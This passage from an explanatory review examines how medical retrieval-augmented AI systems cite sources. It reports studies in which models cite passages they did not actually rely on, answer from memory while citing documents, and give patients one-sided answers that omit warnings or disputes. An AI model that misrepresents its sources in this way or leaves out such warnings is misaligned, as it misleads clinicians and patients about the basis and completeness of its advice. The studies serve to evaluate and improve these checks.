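Sivakumar and colleagues describe the 20 lucky guesses as correct answers without evidence, but neither test checks whether an answer is correct. The 29 and 20 answers in the first column add up to 49, but the system got only 42 questions right, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. A safer estimate is that at least eight of the 42 correct answers had no retrieved source, because the passages contained the answer to only 34 questions. Some of these probably came from the model's memory, since Llama answered 35% of the questions correctly without any documents.

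The judge's scores may also be unreliable. In 20 of the 25 cases where the software found no answer in the passages, the judge still rated the system as having followed them. Either the judge was too lenient or the software missed answers that the guideline worded differently. The study used 59 questions and a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in current systems, but it shows why a developer should record both whether each answer is correct and whether the passages support it.

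Checking support and truth separately is still reasonable. Specialists can review a guideline once, before it enters the document collection, and a support check can then compare thousands of explanations with it. Checking every claim directly for truth would take far more expert time, and the experts might not agree. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues describe labels for the truth of medical claims as subjective and treat medical fact-checking as a problem of communication. However, separating the two checks works only if someone has reviewed the documents, which nobody has done for the open web.

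### Accurate sentences that mislead

A support rate is calculated only from the claims an explanation makes, so a missing warning cannot lower it. In the running example, suppose the model had answered the question about propranolol by restating P2, the list of first-line drugs for hypertension. The answer's support rate would be 100% under both standards, but it would not mention that propranolol could cause bronchospasm in a man with asthma.

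Wong and colleagues argue that this happens often when patients search for health information. They wrote 178 searches that a patient might make, covering 13 disputed diagnoses and 28 medical procedures. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the answers included certain facts. The table shows how often they did.

| Search | Fact the answer should include | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
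| The name of a disputed diagnosis | Doctors dispute the diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
| The symptoms of that diagnosis | Doctors dispute the diagnosis | 56% | 69% |
| The complications of a procedure | How often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| The complications of a procedure | The benefits of the procedure | 6% | 10% |

Both services always mentioned the controversy when the search was just the condition's name, so they were able to find it. Searching for the condition's symptoms presupposes that it exists, and the services often answered as if it did.

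The wording of a search also changed which sources the services used. The researchers asked why each procedure was safe and then why it was dangerous, and compared the pages cited in the two answers. They measured overlap as the number of pages cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. At 0.16, two answers that cited ten pages each would share about three. A patient who was afraid of an operation would therefore see mostly different evidence from one who was not.

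An answer can be one-sided even when the page it cites is balanced. When the researchers searched for whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer, the answer mentioned that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. It left out the cited page's point that the operation has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. The sentence about patients' reasons is attributable to the page, but without that context it reads like a reason to have the operation.

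A good support check would catch some of the other examples. Asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, one service began with "yes" and wrote that they can slightly increase the risk. The studies behind the answer found an association but did not show that antibiotics were the cause, so the claim is extrapolated. Another answer described a "significant increase" in a diabetes statistic that rose from 10.3% to 11.6%. The source had called the change statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance. A judge could reasonably accept "significant", although many patients would take it to mean "large".

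Wong and colleagues designed the searches to expose these problems, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary searches produce misleading answers. They spot-checked GPT-4o's labels but did not test what patients understood from the answers. Both services have changed since the study.

One objection is that people should get what they ask for. A patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronizing or make the answer harder to read. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe, and that specialists can use separate tools. The objection is stronger for clinicians, who usually know what a procedure is for, but it is much weaker for contraindications, because a clinician who has forgotten one will not know to ask about it.

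A developer can look for omissions by running the support check in reverse. The checker extracts the warnings, exceptions and disputes from the retrieved passages, then checks whether the explanation includes each one that applies to the patient. For the man with asthma, it would extract the warning about non-selective beta blockers from P1, and an answer that only restated P2 would fail. This check can't find a warning that the search didn't retrieve. To reduce that risk, the system can also search with a neutral version of the question, such as "benefits and risks of double mastectomy".

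### Whether the model used what it cites

A supported citation can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In the final version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, tested whether a model would cite a document just because it contained the right words. The model was Command-R+, which its developer had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The test had four steps:

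1. The model answered a general-knowledge question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. For example, it answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages.
2. The researchers took the cited phrase, "Carl Weathers", and added it to the end of a document that did not support the answer. In one case, this was an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
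3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

In the Nixon case it did, alongside the two original passages. The table shows the results for three kinds of altered document.

| Document that received the phrase | Answers with the same phrase | Cited the altered document |
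|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The altered documents could have contained enough information to answer the question, which would have made citing them legitimate. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had one or all of the documents it had first cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably did not contain the answer, although the difference is smaller than Wallat and colleagues expected.

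In the paper's test, up to 57% of planted phrases received a citation. The paper summarizes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also does not show that the answer came from memory. In the Nixon example, the model could have taken the actor's name from a real source and then cited every document that contained it.

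Khan and Bhuyan reproduced the test in 2026 with a control that the original lacked. They also studied three search agents trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The agents' developers had reported answer quality, but not how many citations were faithful.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured reliance on memory more directly by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. Suppose a passage gives amlodipine's starting dose as 5 mg and a researcher changes it to 4 mg. If the model still answers 5 mg, the dose probably came from its memory. By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could have a citation came from memory, depending on the model. With the most conservative choice of false values, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested that way. Within one family of models,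 larger models relied on memory more.

These rates suggest that models usually follow passages that contain the answer. The rates could still overstate how often models rely on memory, because a model might reject a passage with an obvious error but use one with a plausible dose.

Abbas and colleagues also found that NLI checks were no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from memory. A better NLI classifier would not help, because a model that has memorized the dose as 5 mg will choose a passage that gives 5 mg, and that passage does support the claim.

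In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) tested which of a model's internal values affect its tendency to add a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other. For the question about the capital of Uganda, an important signal was that "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

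The researchers also strengthened the model components involved in citation by 20%. This produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were correct, which suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes in the model. If medical systems work the same way, a model could cite a passage that names the right drug even when it took the fact from memory. However, the main experiments covered one small model with one document at a time, and the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers.

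A common way to measure how much a model relies on each retrieved passage is to remove the passage and see how much the answer changes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) finds that such methods become unreliable when the model has already learned the fact in training. Removing a supporting passage may then barely change the answer, so the passage gets a low score, as an irrelevant one would.

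The researchers tested four such methods on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each question came with three pieces of text from documents used to train the model further and three from documents not used in that training. The methods ranked the pieces quite differently before and after the training, with an agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When the researchers adapted the methods to tell the two kinds of text apart, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. The methods were not designed for that task, and the test was outside medicine. But most models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so clinical guidelines are likely to overlap with their training data too.

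Whether a model relied on a retrieved passage may not always have a single right answer. If a model learned in training that people with asthma should avoid non-selective beta blockers, and P1 contains the same fact, either source could be enough to produce the claim. Removing P1 would then leave the claim unchanged, but that would not prove the model hadn't used P1.

For a clinician deciding whether to accept one claim, support often matters more than reliance. Doctors also remember a dose and then look up a guideline to cite for it, and the guideline is still good evidence for the dose. Reliance matters more for predicting what a system will do when the evidence changes. If a hospital replaces a guideline, a model that keeps answering from memory will continue to give the old advice. A support check can catch this by comparing each new claim with the updated guideline, but a score from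 before the update doesn't show whether it will happen.

Before a hospital relies on the system, staff can test whether its answers depend on the guidelines by changing doses or recommendations in a test copy and checking whether the answers change to match. The altered copy must never reach clinicians. In normal use, Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system could list "model memory" as a source, so that readers know when a statement did not come from a document. However, a model may not be able to report this accurately.

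### Whether readers are right to trust the checks

The trial by Adams and colleagues is the best direct evidence on how clinicians respond to claim-by-claim checking. In the trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Linking each claim to its source guideline raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%.

The effect size was 0.94, so average trust differed by almost one standard deviation. More traditional explanations of a recommendation also increased trust, but by less, with effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.50. The trial is therefore strong evidence that clinicians trust an explanation more when they can see a source for each claim.

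These figures measure how much clinicians trusted the recommendations, not whether they trusted the right ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 15 are wrong. If the trial's percentages applied equally to right and wrong recommendations, the checks would raise the number of wrong ones that clinicians trust from about 4 to about 10, and the number of right ones from about 23 to about 57. Whether this increase in trust is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong recommendations would do.

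The increase could still be a clear improvement. If most of the recommendations were good, trust of 26.9% was too low, and clinicians without the checks would have rejected useful advice. The links also give clinicians a way to find mistakes. Evidence that the checks are accurate has to come from other work, such as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), a validation study by some of the same researchers.

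*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* reports a trial in which thirty urologists assessed answers from UroBot and ChatGPT in ten cancer cases. The trial compared the urologists' trust with the quality of the advice.

| Measure | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

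The urologists also trusted UroBot more than ChatGPT. UroBot's references matched the guidelines down to the subsection and page, whereas 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist. Because the system they trusted more also gave better advice, this trial is somewhat better evidence of warranted trust than one that shows only a rise in trust.

But the same urologists rated both correctness and trust. If a precise citation makes a recommendation look correct, both ratings will rise. The two systems also differed in more than how they displayed their sources. According to *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, UroBot combines GPT-4o with retrieval, so the passages could have improved its advice as well as its citations. And 27% of UroBot's recommendations did not count as correct, but the trial's main results do not show whether the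 urologists trusted those recommendations less than the others.

A model can help physicians on average and still mislead them in particular cases. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Planted errors also lowered physicians' scores in the ChatGPT trial described at the start.

A better trial of claim-by-claim checking would plant errors in some recommendations and randomly assign clinicians to see the recommendations with or without the checks. The researchers would report trust separately for right and wrong recommendations, along with what the clinicians decided to do. The planted errors should include some that a support check can detect, such as a dose that no passage contains, and some that would pass it, such as advice copied accurately from a superseded guideline. With the second kind,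 the checks could make clinicians more likely to follow bad advice, because every claim would have a real source beside it.
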